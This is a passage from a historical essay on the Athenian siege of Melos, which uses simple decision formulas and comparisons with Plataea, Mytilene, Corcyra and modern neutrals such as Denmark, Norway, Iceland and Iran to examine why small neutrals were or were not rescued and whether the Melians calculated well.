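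Athens and Sparta could protect a neutral when they chose to. Under the Peace of Nicias, six northern cities, including Olynthus and Acanthus, would be allies of neither side, and Athens would not attack them as long as they paid a fixed tribute. Nobody proposed a similar compromise at Melos. Sparta had won these terms for cities it was handing back to Athens, but it won nothing for Melos.

Sparta had already abandoned Scione, a city that had gone over to the Spartan general Brasidas. The Athenians were besieging it when Athens and Sparta made peace. The treaty freed the Peloponnesian soldiers inside and let Athens deal with the city as it pleased. Athens took Scione that summer and killed the men. Anyone in Melos who knew of this clause had a recent example of what Sparta would give up for peace.

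Sparta's victory at Mantinea in 418 made it more secure but no better able to reach Melos. The Spartans and their allies killed some 1,100 opponents and reportedly lost about 300 Spartans. According to Thucydides, this one battle ended the talk of Spartan cowardice and slowness that had followed the surrender on Sphacteria. The Spartans therefore had less need to prove themselves with a risky expedition than they would have had three years earlier.

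The Spartans were also busy with Argos, their old enemy on land, and even there, where they could march, the help they gave their friends was late and half-hearted. After Mantinea they had helped to install a friendly oligarchy in Argos, and in 417 the Argive democrats rose against it. For a long time the Spartans ignored the oligarchs' messages. Eventually they postponed a festival and marched, but on the way they learned that the oligarchs had lost, and they went home to hold the festival. They attacked Argive territory the next winter, too late for the men who had asked for help. According to Thucydides, they set out against Argos again the winter after that, while Melos was starving, but turned back at the frontier because the sacrifices were unfavourable.

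Melos needed ships, and Sparta relied on its allies for most of its fleet. The Melians had suggested that Sparta might send others in its place, and the obvious candidate was Corinth, a naval power in the Peloponnesian League. The Corinthians did begin fighting Athens in the summer of the siege, but over private quarrels that nothing connects with Melos. The previous winter they had not even joined Sparta's march on Argos.

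Sparta also had little to gain. Thucydides mentions no Melian fleet, and the island's harbours were of little use to Sparta while it had no navy in the Aegean.

### Plataea, 429–427

Eleven years before the siege of Melos, two other cities had waited for a great power to save them. One was Plataea, which Sparta attacked and Athens had promised to help.

Plataea was a small city north-west of Athens and had been its ally for some ninety years. Neighbouring Thebes, an ally of Sparta, had already tried to seize it once. In the summer of 429 the Spartan king Archidamus arrived with the Peloponnesian army. The Plataeans reminded him that after the Greeks beat the Persians near their city, a Spartan commander had declared it independent and called on all the allies to defend it. Archidamus answered that they could keep their independence by staying out of the war. In Thucydides' account, he asked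 them to "join neither side, but receive both as friends". The Melians later asked Athens for nearly the same terms.

The Plataeans objected that their wives and children were in Athens. They also doubted that anyone would protect their neutrality once Archidamus had left, since the Athenians might take the city, or the Thebans might use their right of entry to seize it. Archidamus then offered to hold Plataea in trust until the war ended. The Plataeans would hand over their houses and land, with a count of their fruit trees, and live where they liked. Sparta would pay them an allowance during the war and return everything afterward.

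The Plataeans asked for a truce so that they could consult Athens. The Athenians replied that they had never abandoned Plataea, that they would help it "according to their ability", and that the Plataeans must keep the alliance their fathers had sworn. The Plataeans then refused Archidamus's offer.

Athens could do very little for Plataea, which lay inland. To relieve it, the Athenians would have had to fight the Peloponnesian army in the open, which they had avoided since the war began. The besiegers spent seventy days raising an earth mound against the city wall, then tried to burn the city, and finally walled it in. The people inside were 400 Plataeans, 80 Athenians and 110 women who baked the bread.

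Thucydides describes the end of this siege alongside the revolt of Mytilene, in the part of his third book annotated in *The Revolt of Mytilene, 428-427 B.C.* (Trumbull, 2007). By the winter of 428/7 the defenders were running out of food and saw no hope of relief from Athens. On a stormy night, 212 of them climbed over the enemy's walls and escaped. The rest surrendered the next summer on the promise of a trial. Five Spartan judges asked each man whether he had done Sparta or its allies any service in the war, and had him killed when he said no. According to Thucydides, they killed at least 200 Plataeans and 25 Athenians. The women became slaves, and the Thebans later razed the city.

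The Spartan judges justified the killings partly by Plataea's refusal to be neutral. Thucydides thinks they mainly wanted to please the Thebans, whom Sparta considered useful in the war. Athens did look after the surviving Plataeans, and in 421 it gave them the land of Scione, whose men it had just killed.

### Mytilene, 428–427

Mytilene, on the island of Lesbos, had much more to offer a rescuer than Melos did, because it was one of the last members of the Athenian alliance with a fleet of its own. Its leaders had approached Sparta before the war, and the Spartans had turned them away. In 428 they revolted anyway, earlier than planned because their neighbours had warned Athens. Athenian ships soon blockaded the city's harbours.

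The Mytilenean envoys put their case to Sparta and its allies at Olympia. In the speech that Thucydides gives them in *The Peloponnesian War*, they began with justice and ended with an appeal to Zeus, but they also made a strong argument from Sparta's interest. They offered "a large navy, which is your great want", and argued that the allies who paid for Athens's power would decide the war. They added that by helping Mytilene, the Spartans could refute the charge that they did not support rebels.

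The Spartans accepted Mytilene as an ally and made a real attempt to help. They called the league's forces to the Isthmus of Corinth and prepared equipment to haul ships across it. But their allies were bringing in the harvest and were tired of campaigning, so they came slowly. Athens manned a hundred more ships and raided the Peloponnesian coast, and the Spartans went home. They then ordered forty ships from the cities of the league. Late that winter a Spartan named Salaethus slipped into Mytilene along the bed of a stream and told the Mytileneans that the fleet would come and that an army would invade Attica, the territory of Athens. They had been considering terms with the Athenians, but now dropped the idea.

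Sparta kept both promises in the summer of 427. Its army did more damage in Attica than in all but one of its earlier invasions, but the Athenians continued the siege of Mytilene. The Melians later predicted that Sparta could help them by attacking Athens elsewhere, but Mytilene was a good reason to doubt that this would work.

The fleet, under the admiral Alcidas, wasted time sailing round the Peloponnese and did not hurry afterwards. Meanwhile, food was running out in Mytilene. Salaethus gave the common people heavy armour to attack the besiegers, but once armed, they threatened to make their own peace unless the authorities shared out the remaining food. The government then surrendered. Alcidas reached the mainland coast about seven days after the city fell, by Thucydides' reckoning. One of his officers urged a surprise attack by night, while the Athenians were still careless from their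 victory. Exiles who had joined the fleet wanted him to seize a coastal city and spread the revolt from there. Alcidas rejected both plans and fled home across the open sea.

Sparta's attempt to help probably made things worse for Mytilene. Salaethus's message had kept the city from negotiating while it still had food. In the text Trumbull annotates, the Athenians first voted to kill all the men, angered most that a Peloponnesian fleet had dared to cross the Aegean to help. They reversed that vote but still executed the men they held most responsible, more than a thousand according to Thucydides' text, though some historians suspect a copying error for about thirty. They also pulled down the city's walls, took its ships and divided most of the land on Lesbos among Athenian shareholders.

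### When a rival will help

A simple condition accounts for much of this. Let *V* be what the rival itself gains if the weak party survives, *q* the chance that its help succeeds, and *C* the cost of helping. A rival that acts for its own advantage will help when

*q* × *V* > *C*

Suppose, for illustration, that the rival values the weak party's survival at *V* = 10, the chance of success is *q* = 0.2 and the cost of the expedition is *C* = 5. The expected gain is 0.2 × 10 = 2, which is less than 5, so the rival stays at home even though it values the weak party's survival at twice the cost of the expedition. If nothing else changed, it would send the expedition only if the chance of success rose above one half or the cost fell below 2.

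If *V* is close to zero, say 0.1, even certain success would bring a gain of only 0.1, which would justify hardly any expedition. Stronger walls or a faster fleet can help a weak party if the rival already wants it to survive, but they do almost nothing if the rival is indifferent.

Sparta valued Mytilene's navy enough to attempt a rescue, but Alcidas's caution ruined the chance of success. Athens had reasons to value Plataea, but rescuing it would have meant fighting a land battle that Athens expected to lose. For Melos, the value of the ally, the chance of success and the consequences of a rescue were all unfavourable. Sparta had little use for the island, had few ships to send and would have had to reopen the war.

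The condition leaves out the trust of Sparta's friends, which the Melians had appealed to. A state can win some of that trust by attempting a rescue, even if it fails. If the attempt itself is worth *R*, the rival helps when *q* × *V* + *R* > *C*. In the first example, the rival would help only if *R* were more than 3.

Sparta had a reputation to protect. When Corinth refused to join the peace in 421, it said that it could not betray its allies in the north, but Thucydides calls this a pretext and says that Corinth's real grievance was over places Athens had not returned. By 416 Sparta had survived the loss of Mytilene and the abandonment of Scione, and had won at Mantinea. It had little reason to think that losing Melos, which was not even an ally, would do more harm.

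### The return of the Melians

A rescue had become easy by 405, eleven years after the Athenian landing. That year the Spartan admiral Lysander destroyed the Athenian fleet in the Hellespont, and nearly all of Athens's remaining allies deserted it. On his way to Athens he stopped at Aegina, whose people the Athenians had expelled early in the war. Xenophon reports in *Hellenica* that Lysander gathered as many Aeginetans as he could and gave them back their city, and did the same for the Melians and others who had lost theirs. He then blockaded the port of Athens with 150 ships.

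Plutarch, a Greek biographer who wrote some five centuries later, adds in his *Life of Lysander* that the survivors of Scione also went home, and that all the Greeks were pleased to see it. With no Athenian fleet to oppose him, Lysander could be almost certain to succeed with almost no effort or loss, so even a small gain made it worthwhile. Although it came too late for the men Athens had killed, returning the survivors removed Athenian settlers from an Aegean harbour and pleased the rest of Greece.

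The surviving Melians returned as subjects of Sparta, without the independence they had refused to surrender to Athens in 416. Modern histories of the island describe a government of ten men, supported by a Spartan garrison and a harmost, or military governor. Lysander imposed boards of ten on many cities, and Plutarch writes that he had many citizens killed or banished as he did so.

### What the balance protected

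Greece had something like a balance of power in 416, with Athens supreme at sea, Sparta supreme on land, and neither able to dominate the other. Such a balance could also protect a smaller state that might tip it. The Mytileneans told the Spartans that Athens had left them independent partly because it feared their navy might join Sparta's. Melos could not tip the balance, so Athens could take it at little risk and with little loss to Sparta.

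The Mytileneans also gave a reason for a hegemon to care about small states. They said that Athens had used its stronger allies to subdue the weaker ones first, so that the strong would have no friends left when their own turn came. A power that ignores each small loss may eventually face a much stronger enemy. This was probably the best case for helping Melos, but it required Sparta to risk a war over a single island that added very little to Athenian power, and Sparta went on to win the Peloponnesian War without having saved it.

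Smaller states also had reason to worry when the two hegemons got on well. The Peace of Nicias allowed Athens and Sparta to agree to change its terms without asking their allies. Thucydides says this clause caused a panic in the Peloponnese, where people suspected the two were combining against everyone else's freedom. Many cities there wanted to ally with Argos instead.

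## Did either side calculate well?

With no Spartan help in sight, the Melians had to weigh their chance of holding out alone against the terms Athens offered. Whether refusal was sensible depends on that chance and on how much each Melian stood to lose by submitting.

### When resistance pays

The comparison of tribute with resistance works on any scale of values. Suppose a Melian values freedom at *f*, subjection to Athens at *s* and destruction at *d*. If resistance succeeds with probability *p*, it is the better choice when

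*p* × *f* + (1 − *p*) × *d* > *s*

Rearranging this gives the lowest chance of success that justifies a fight:

*p* > (*s* − *d*) / (*f* − *d*)

Let *f* be 100 and *d* be 0. A member of the ruling council, who would lose his office under Athens, might value subjection at only 20, so he should resist if the chance of success is above 20 per cent. A farmer with no office to lose might value it at 80, and should resist only if the chance is above 80 per cent. With these illustrative numbers, at any chance between 20 and 80 per cent the councillor would want the city to resist and the farmer would want it to submit, even if they agreed completely about the military situation.

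Hervey (2018), in *Rationality, Realism, and the Melian Dialogue*, points out that most of Athens's subjects became democracies, so the oligarchs on the Melian council could expect to lose power even if they accepted the terms. The envoys promised the Melians their land but said nothing about who would govern it.

The Melians' actual chance of success was probably well below 20 per cent. Bosworth estimates that even the garrison Athens left for the siege was as large as the island's whole male population. The one piece of evidence in the Melians' favour was that refusing to submit had worked in 426. But Nicias had other operations to carry out that summer, while the fleet of 416 had come for Melos alone.

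### The people outside the room

The split between rulers and people is central to Bosworth's argument that the Athenian envoys spoke harshly to save lives. With the army already ashore, the only open question was whether the Melians would surrender before the troops did any damage. The envoys faced perhaps a few dozen men, who had the most to lose by surrendering, and polite language would have let them keep believing that a compromise was possible.

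Bosworth also thinks the oligarchs kept the envoys away from the people because some citizens would have wanted to give in. He cites a later case in which the government of Mantinea refused to let the Spartan king Agesilaus speak to its assembly, although Sparta was then weak and unpopular. Melos was in far more danger, so its rulers had more reason to worry about what their citizens might hear.

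Mende, a neighbour of Scione in the north, shows that a quick end to resistance could save a city's people. It too went over to Brasidas in 423, but it fell quickly because its citizens were divided, and the Athenian generals stopped their soldiers from massacring the population. They let the Mendeans keep their property and constitution and told them to try the men responsible for the revolt themselves. Scione held out for two years, and Athens killed its men. An ordinary Melian who knew both stories had good reason to favour an early surrender, but a leading oligarch might have feared being put on trial like the men who led Mende's revolt.

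Some evidence suggests that the Melians were divided, but the evidence is limited. The envoys guessed that the people would be easier to persuade, and someone eventually betrayed the city. In *Project Fear*, Serafim (2026) treats the betrayal as a principal–agent problem, in which people who act for others have different interests from those they represent. But the Melians held out under siege for months and twice captured part of the Athenian wall, which would have been difficult if most of their soldiers had wanted to surrender.

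Even if the envoys meant to save lives, they used only some of the available means. According to the formula, Athens could make resistance less attractive by convincing the Melians that they would lose, by making defeat worse, or by making subjection better. The envoys spent nearly all their effort on the first two and described the terms of subjection in a single sentence near the end. A promise that the council could stay in office might have raised the value a ruler placed on subjection from 20 to 60, and with it the chance of success he needed to justify resisting from 20 to 60 per cent. The generals may have had no authority to promise this, but Athens did tolerate oligarchies in some allied cities, including Chios.

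### The case for refusing

The simplest defence of the Melians is that they valued independence so highly that subjection was hardly better than death. The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow reads them this way. In the formula, *s* then equals *d*, and any chance of success is enough to justify resistance. Hervey objects that the Melians agreed to discuss the safety of their city, which people indifferent to survival would have no reason to do. He adds that subjection need not last. Thebes and other Greek cities had submitted to Persia and recovered their independence when the Persians lost.

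The possibility of later freedom makes submission more attractive. If a ruler who values subjection at 20 sees a one-in-four chance of regaining freedom later, submission is worth 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 20 = 40 to him, and he needs twice as good a chance of success before he should fight. Bosworth's example is Carystus, a city on the island of Euboea whose people survived a humiliating history. It refused to help the Persians in 490, saw them ravage its land, and gave in. Ten years later it supplied ships to the Persian king Xerxes, so the victorious Greeks ravaged its land again and took money from it. Later it fought Athens over joining the Delian League and again came to terms.

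In a milder version of the argument from honour, the Melians may have cared about survival but also thought that resisting was worth something in itself. If that value is *h* and the chance of success is 5 per cent, fighting is worth 5 + *h*, so the ruler should fight if *h* is above 15 and the farmer only if it is above 75. Honour can therefore justify the rulers' refusal fairly easily, though they were also risking other people's lives for it.

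The Melians also had grounds to distrust the offer. Athens had turned an alliance of volunteers into an empire and had raised the tribute steeply in 425/4. If the Melians accepted an alliance, they would have little protection against a larger demand the next year. Hervey accepts that this risk made submission less attractive but argues that submission was still better than death or slavery. That seems right, since even heavily taxed subjects of Athens kept their lives and cities as long as they did not revolt.

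Finally, a small state that makes itself hard to conquer may deter attacks on others. This argument is strongest where many similar states remain free. By 416 Melos was the only island of any importance in the Aegean still outside Athenian control, so few neighbours were left to benefit from its example, and the Melians alone would have suffered for setting it.

### Gambling to avoid a loss

In 2014, Josiah Ober and Tomer Perry suggested a psychological explanation of the Melians' refusal, based on prospect theory. Under this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they already have, and often gamble to escape a loss that otherwise looks certain. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who proposed the theory in 1979, asked people to choose between a sure loss of 3,000 and an 80 per cent chance of losing 4,000. The gamble had a larger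 expected loss, 3,200, but 92 per cent chose it.

The Melians' reference point was 700 years of independence, so submission was a certain loss. Resistance would probably bring a much greater loss, but it left a small chance of losing nothing. As Hervey sets out their argument, Ober and Perry concede that the Melians would have submitted if they had weighed each outcome only by its probability. In their account, the gamble itself had an extra attraction that tipped the decision. Hervey writes this attraction as a premium, *A*, added to the value of fighting in the same place where *h* stood for honour. The refusal alone therefore cannot show whether the Melians were acting on a principle or making a predictable mistake.

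Serafim uses the same theory to argue that the Athenians' threats backfired. A threat is meant to frighten people into the safe option, but the Athenians made submission look like ruin too, which pushed the Melians towards the gamble. If he is right, the blunt language that Bosworth calls humane helped to cause the outcome it was meant to prevent. But many Greek cities faced the same certain loss and submitted. Prospect theory can help to explain why the Melians were tempted to fight, but not why they, unlike Carystus, chose to do so.

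Another explanation is that the Melians misjudged the odds. The political theorists Leo Strauss and Clifford Orwin argue that the Melians overrated their chances because they thought the gods favoured the just. People may gamble to avoid a loss even when they agree with their opponent about the odds, but in the dialogue the two sides plainly disagree, and Hervey finds a good deal of evidence there for a misjudgment. The two explanations are compatible, since people who badly want a gamble to succeed may also overrate its chances.

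Dal Borgo (2019), in *The Melian Dilemma*, models the talks as an ultimatum, in which one side makes a single offer and the other can only accept or refuse. She gives the Melians 1 for independence, a fraction *x* for submission and −1 for destruction. Athens gets 1 − *x* if they submit and 0 if it has to destroy them. If refusal means certain destruction, as the Athenians insisted, the Melians should accept any *x* above −1. If they have some chance of winning, then by the earlier formula they should fight only when that chance exceeds (*x* + 1)/2, which is 60 per cent when *x* is 0.2 and 50 per cent when *x* is 0. The Melians need a better chance of winning to justify fighting under Dal Borgo's figures than under the earlier ones, because she counts destruction as a loss as large as the value of independence.

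She leaves out the damage war does to each side, since the speakers hardly mention it, but this damage ought to make a bargain possible. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that because fighting harms both sides, there is normally some settlement that each would prefer to war. Suppose control of Melos is worth 100, Athens has a 95 per cent chance of winning, and war would do 10 worth of damage to Athens and 20 to the Melians. Athens can expect 95 − 10 = 85 from fighting, and the Melians 5 − 20 = −15. Any deal that gives Athens between 85 and 100, and the Melians the rest, is better for both. But if the Melians believe they have a 40 per cent chance, they expect 40 − 20 = 20 and will demand at least that. Athens still wants at least 85, so the two demands add up to 105, more than the 100 available, and no deal is possible.

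Dal Borgo thinks the Athenians were also overconfident. They were right that they would win, but the siege was harder than they expected. They lost some months and some money through this mistake, much less than the Melians, whose own mistake led to the loss of their city.

### Did terror keep the empire quiet?

Athens attacked Melos mainly to impress its own subjects, so the expedition has to be judged by what those subjects did next. In the formula, the massacre lowered *d* for any city thinking of revolt. A subject city that values freedom at 100, its present condition at 60 and a failed revolt at 0 should revolt if its chance of success is above 60 per cent. If the example of Melos lowers the value of a failed revolt to −100, the city needs a chance above 80 per cent.

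Terror of this kind can also backfire. In the debate over Mytilene in 427, Diodotus warned the Athenians that if they killed rebels who surrendered, every rebel city would hold out to the end. Athens would then spend more on each siege and capture a ruined city that could pay no tribute. According to Thucydides, the Melians surrendered unconditionally and Athens killed the men anyway, which gave other cities reason to either submit at once or never surrender.

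No large revolt followed in the next three years, but Athens then destroyed its own reputation for strength. In the summer after Melos fell, it sent an expedition to conquer Syracuse in Sicily. The Strategy Bridge's *Prospect Theory and the Problem of Strategy* (2017) puts the force at over 130 triremes and some 5,000 hoplites. Athens later sent a second fleet, but by the autumn of 413 the Syracusans and their allies had destroyed both forces, and Athens had lost most of its ships and many thousands of men.

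That winter, Thucydides writes, Athens's subjects were eager to revolt even when they lacked the power to. Envoys from Euboea, Lesbos, Chios and Erythrae asked Sparta for help. Chios revolted in 412, and Erythrae, Clazomenae, Miletus and Mytilene soon followed. Rhodes, Thasos, Byzantium and most of Euboea had also revolted by the end of 411. Chios and Lesbos had both sent ships to the siege of Melos, so some of their citizens had seen how Athens treated cities that resisted it.

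Thucydides remarks that the Chians were cautious and revolted only once they had strong allies and even the Athenians could not deny how badly things stood. They seem to have reasoned much as the formula suggests. The fate of Melos may have raised the chance of success they required before revolting, but the disaster in Sicily and the promise of Spartan ships raised their estimate of that chance by much more. The envoys had been right that subjects watched Athens for signs of weakness, but destroying Melos could not make Athens look strong after it lost a fleet in Sicily.

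Nobody can isolate the effect of Melos on the loyalty of Athens's subjects. The empire was fairly quiet from 416 to 413, but Athens then had an unbeaten navy and an official peace with Sparta, either of which could explain that. Its subjects also had the earlier example of Scione. After 413 Athens was weak, Sparta was building a fleet and Persia was beginning to pay for it, so revolts would have been likely whatever had happened at Melos. Some cities may have stayed loyal because they feared the same fate, and others may have revolted because they hated Athens for it, but no source records a city giving either reason.

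Perusek suggests reading Melos and Sicily together, as a story in which the strong misjudge their position, overreach and lose. The easy argument at Melos may have encouraged the Athenians to think the same way about Sicily, a much larger island. But they had been interested in Sicily since the 420s, and conquering Melos gave them neither the motive nor the means to invade it.

### Athens under siege

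The Melians had warned at 5.90 that Athens might one day need the fairness it was refusing them. Athens needed it eleven years later, in 405, when Lysander defeated its fleet and his allies met to decide what to do with the prisoners. Xenophon reports that the allies complained of Athenian outrages, including a vote to cut off the right hand of every man captured alive and the drowning of two captured crews. They executed all the Athenian prisoners except Adeimantus, who was spared, according to Xenophon, because he alone had opposed the vote in the assembly. Some people said that he had betrayed the fleet. If Xenophon's reason is the true one, the episode supports the Melians' argument, since the allies spared Adeimantus for his restraint.

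Xenophon writes that nobody in Athens slept the night the news arrived. The Athenians mourned the dead, but even more themselves, because they expected to suffer what they had done to the Melians. Xenophon names the Melians first, before Histiaea, Scione, Torone and Aegina. Later, under siege by land and sea, the Athenians thought they were about to suffer what they had inflicted on small states "not in retaliation, but in wantonness".

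This fear made the Athenians hold out. People were already starving when they refused to ask for peace, and when the food ran out they offered to join Sparta's alliance only if they could keep their walls and their port. The Spartans sent the Athenian envoys home. Xenophon adds that the Athenians imprisoned Archestratus for advising them to accept a Spartan demand to pull down part of the long walls. They had told the Melians not to stake a city on hope, but they now did much the same. Their treatment of places like Melos helps to explain why they held out while Athenians died of hunger, because people who expect a massacre have little reason to surrender.

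In the end the Athenians sent Theramenes, a leading politician, to Sparta with full powers to make peace. The Spartans called a congress of their allies, and Livius' *Xenophon on the surrender of Athens* estimates that organising and holding it took at least two months, while the Athenians went on starving. The Corinthians, Thebans and many others called for the destruction of Athens. The Spartans refused, saying they would not enslave a Greek city that had done great service when Greece was in its greatest danger (the Persian invasions). Athens had to pull down the long walls and the walls of its port, hand over all but about twelve of its ships, take back its exiles and follow Sparta in war.

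Sparta also had an interest in sparing Athens. Thebes and Corinth were growing stronger and were already difficult allies, and a weak Athens under a friendly government would help keep them in check. Most modern historians give this reason considerable weight. Since gratitude and interest were both reasons to spare Athens in 404, nobody can tell how much each counted.

Both sides at Melos were partly right. The Athenians said that Sparta was not cruel to defeated rivals, and Sparta did spare them when Athens lost the war. They expected the danger to come from their own subjects, but the loudest calls for their destruction came from Corinth and Thebes, which had never been subjects of Athens. The Melians were right that Athens could fall, and that if it did, others would want terrible revenge and an appeal to something other than power might matter. The Spartans even accepted an argument that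 the Athenian envoys had declined to use at Melos, that beating the Persians gave Athens a claim on other Greeks. But the massacre at Melos did not stop Sparta from showing mercy, so the Melians were wrong if they meant that cruelty to the weak would lead to Athens' destruction.

Melos remained an embarrassment to Athens for decades. In about 380 the Athenian writer Isocrates published his *Panegyricus*, which argues that Athens deserved to lead the Greeks again, and he still had to answer critics who brought up Melos and Scione. He replied that Athens had punished only people who were at war with it, that no loyal ally had been treated this way, and that nobody could rule so many cities without punishing offenders. Some forty years later, in the *Panathenaicus*, he complained that critics dwelt on islets many Greeks had never heard of, while the Spartans had ruined great cities.

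His strongest point is the one about loyal allies. It would have been a good reason for the Melians to accept the Athenian terms, but it is a poor defence of the attack. Melos had never been an ally of Athens, so it could not have been a disloyal one, and it was at war with Athens only because Athens had invaded it.

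## How have other neutrals between two great powers fared?

Thera, Corcyra, Argos and Camarina, like Melos, tried for a time to keep out of the rivalry between Athens and Sparta, and neither power destroyed any of them. In modern wars, great powers have seized some neutrals and left others alone. A few hand-picked cases can show how neutrality holds or breaks down, but not how often each happens.

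### Thera

Thera, modern Santorini, is the closest match to Melos, since it too was a Spartan colony outside the Athenian alliance and within easy reach of the Athenian fleet. In 425/4 Athens assessed Thera's tribute at 5 talents and that of Melos at 15, according to Attic Inscriptions Online's translation of the list.

An assessment alone proves little, since Melos was on the same list and never paid. Attic Inscriptions Online's *Decrees about the tribute of the Delian League ("Kleonymos' Decree")*, usually dated to 426/5, provides better evidence because it includes a special clause about money from the Samians and the Therans. Samos had revolted, lost, and agreed to repay Athens for the cost of defeating it, so Thera may have owed a similar debt after giving in to force. No ancient writer describes Thera's submission. Livius' *Thera* places the island in the Peloponnesian League at the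 start of the war, which would make it an enemy that changed sides, but Thucydides mentions it at that point only as an exception to Athenian control of the Cyclades.

The Therans could offer Athens little except money and could withhold nothing it needed. They became tributaries and kept their island, which the Greek kings of Egypt used as a port a century later. Their submission probably made things harder for the Melians, whose independence now stood out more to Athens's subjects.

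### Corcyra

Corcyra (modern Corfu) had much more to bargain with. It lies off the north-west coast of Greece and had always refused alliances to avoid being drawn into a war. In the 430s it quarrelled with Corinth, its mother city, over a colony on the Adriatic. Corcyra won the first sea battle without help, but Corinth then spent two years building ships and hiring rowers from all over Greece. In 433 Corcyra asked Athens for an alliance. In the speech Thucydides gives its envoys, they admit that their isolation had turned out to be "folly and weakness".

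In Thucydides' account, Corcyra's envoys made two good arguments that an alliance would serve Athens' interests. Greece had only three significant fleets, and if Corinth captured Corcyra's, Athens would have to fight two of them at once. Corcyra was also a convenient stop on the coastal route to Italy and Sicily. It was free to join Athens because the peace that Athens and Sparta had sworn in 446/5 allowed a state allied with neither to join whichever it liked (Thucydides, 1.35). As far as anyone knows, that clause gave no protection to a state that wanted to remain uncommitted.

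The Athenian assembly leaned towards Corinth on the first day of debate and towards Corcyra on the second. It agreed only to a defensive alliance, to avoid breaking the peace, and sent ten ships. Thucydides says the Athenians expected war anyway and did not want Corinth to get the Corcyraean fleet, but also hoped the two navies would weaken each other.

Stadter (1983), in *The Motives for Athens' Alliance with Corcyra (Thuc. 1.44)*, argues that Athens chose to send ten ships with this in mind. In his view, fifty might have frightened the Corinthians away or given Corcyra a great victory, while ten would encourage Corcyra to fight without making it safe. At the battle of Sybota, Corcyra lost 70 of its 120 ships and the Corinthian side lost 30 of 150. Athens sent another twenty ships, which Stadter attributes to worry that it had miscalculated. Thucydides' account supports Stadter on the motive,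 but the precise calculation behind the ten ships is Stadter's guess.

By the test applied earlier to Sparta's rescues, Athens valued Corcyra enough to help it. But Athens mainly wanted to keep Corcyra's fleet out of Corinth's hands, and it would achieve that almost as well if the ships were sunk as if they joined its side.

Corcyra tried to return to neutrality in 427. Corinth had sent home some of the men it captured at Sybota, on the understanding that they would detach the city from Athens. The freed men killed the leader of the pro-Athenian party and carried a decree that Corcyra would admit warships from either side only one at a time. Civil war followed. According to Thucydides, a Peloponnesian fleet of 53 ships arrived while the Corcyraeans hurried to man sixty of their own. A larger Athenian fleet then scared the Peloponnesians off, and while it lay in the harbour the democrats massacred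 their opponents. Stadter suggests that Athens's deliberately limited help to Corcyra may have been one cause of the civil war, since it gave the former prisoners reason to think Athens a dangerous ally. Corcyra stayed on the Athenian side, but as a minor naval power.

### Argos and Camarina

Argos did better than any other neutral for as long as it stayed out of the war. It had a large army and was Sparta's old enemy in the Peloponnese, but it had a thirty-year treaty with Sparta and was at peace with Athens. Neither power demanded more. Sparta could march there easily, but an attack would have brought a strong city into the war on Athens's side, and Athens had no reason to attack a possible ally. Thucydides writes that in 421 the Argives were in an excellent position because they had carried none of the burden of the war and had profited from peace with both sides.

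Argos's treaty with Sparta was about to expire when the Corinthians, angry at the Peace of Nicias, urged Argos to lead a league of independent cities for mutual defence. The Argives appointed twelve men to make alliances with any Greeks who wished, though an alliance with Athens or Sparta would need the consent of the Argive people. The Argives expected a war with Sparta and hoped to replace it as leader of the Peloponnese.

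Mantinea, Elis, Corinth and some northern cities joined the Argive league, but it did not stay independent for long. In 420 Alcibiades invited the Argives to come to Athens with the Mantineans and Eleans and propose an alliance. They did, and Corinth moved back towards Sparta. Two years later Argos and its new partners lost the battle of Mantinea. The Argives then signed a treaty with Sparta and, according to Thucydides, voted to receive no Athenian envoys until Athens gave up its forts in the Peloponnese. Fighting between oligarchs and democrats in Argos soon followed.

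Camarina, on the south coast of Sicily, had treaties with both sides when Athens attacked Syracuse in 415. That winter both sent envoys to ask for Camarina's help. The Syracusans suspected that the Camarinaeans had held back in the first battle and might change sides now that Athens had won (Thucydides, 6.75). Their spokesman Hermocrates complained of "lukewarm" support and warned the citizens that they were next in danger.

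According to Thucydides, the Camarinaeans liked the Athenians, though they suspected them of meaning to enslave Sicily, but they feared Syracuse more because it was so near. They had already sent Syracuse a few horsemen, fearing that it might win without their help. They decided to go on helping it as little as they could, but told both sides that, as allies of each, they could keep their oaths only by aiding neither.

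Camarina's neutrality was close to what the Melians had offered the year before. It was not quite honest, but it worked, because Athens and Syracuse were busy with each other and whichever attacked Camarina would have driven it to the other. Both needed something from the city, so they tried to persuade it. In 413, when Athens was plainly losing, Camarina sent Syracuse about 1,100 men.

### Neutrals seized to keep them from a rival

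Great powers have often attacked modern neutrals to keep a rival from using their resources. In 1807, Denmark was neutral between Britain and Napoleon's France. It had a good fleet at Copenhagen, but most of its army was in the south, guarding against the French. When France and Russia made peace that July, the British feared that Napoleon would force the Danes to hand over their ships. They demanded the fleet before he could, offering an alliance and promising to return the ships after the war. Sparta had offered to hold Plataea in trust on similar terms.

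The Danish crown prince refused. British forces landed, bombarded Copenhagen for three nights, killed at least several hundred civilians and sailed home with the Danish fleet. Denmark then allied itself with France and lost Norway in the settlement of 1814. Britain had kept the ships out of Napoleon's reach but turned a neutral into an enemy, as the Melians had said such attacks would.

Norway in 1940 had far clearer legal protection than any Greek city. A chapter on neutrality published by E-IR, a website on international relations, explains that the 1907 Hague rules forbade belligerents to violate neutral territory. But every winter, when ice closed the northern Baltic, Germany's supply of Swedish iron ore went by rail to the Norwegian port of Narvik and then south by ship through Norwegian waters. Britain wanted to stop these shipments, while Germany wanted to protect them and gain naval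 bases. On 8 April the British laid mines in Norwegian waters and had troops ready to land, and the Germans invaded the next morning.

Germany invaded Norway and Denmark on the same morning. Britain and France sent troops to help Norway, which no one did for Melos, but the effort failed within two months and the Germans stayed until 1945. Denmark stopped fighting within hours, and its government continued to run domestic affairs under occupation until 1943.

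The fall of Denmark left Iceland, which shared the Danish king, exposed in the Atlantic. Britain invited the Icelanders to join the Allies, but they declined. On 10 May 1940, about 750 British marines landed at Reykjavik to keep the island from Germany. Iceland had no army. Its government protested, asked people to treat the soldiers as guests, and accepted Britain's promises to pay compensation and withdraw after the war. American troops took over the next year by agreement, and Iceland became a republic in 1944.

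Iran had long kept some of its independence by playing Britain and Russia off against each other. That stopped working in June 1941, when Germany attacked the Soviet Union and so made it Britain's ally. Both wanted the Iranian railway as a supply route, and Britain also wanted to secure the oilfields. They told the Shah to expel the Germans living in Iran, and when his response did not satisfy them, they invaded from north and south on 25 August. The Iranian army stopped fighting within days, and the Shah abdicated in September. Peloponnesian cities had feared that Athens and Sparta would combine against them in a similar way when the two suddenly became allies in 421 BC.

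### Sweden and the Cold War buffers

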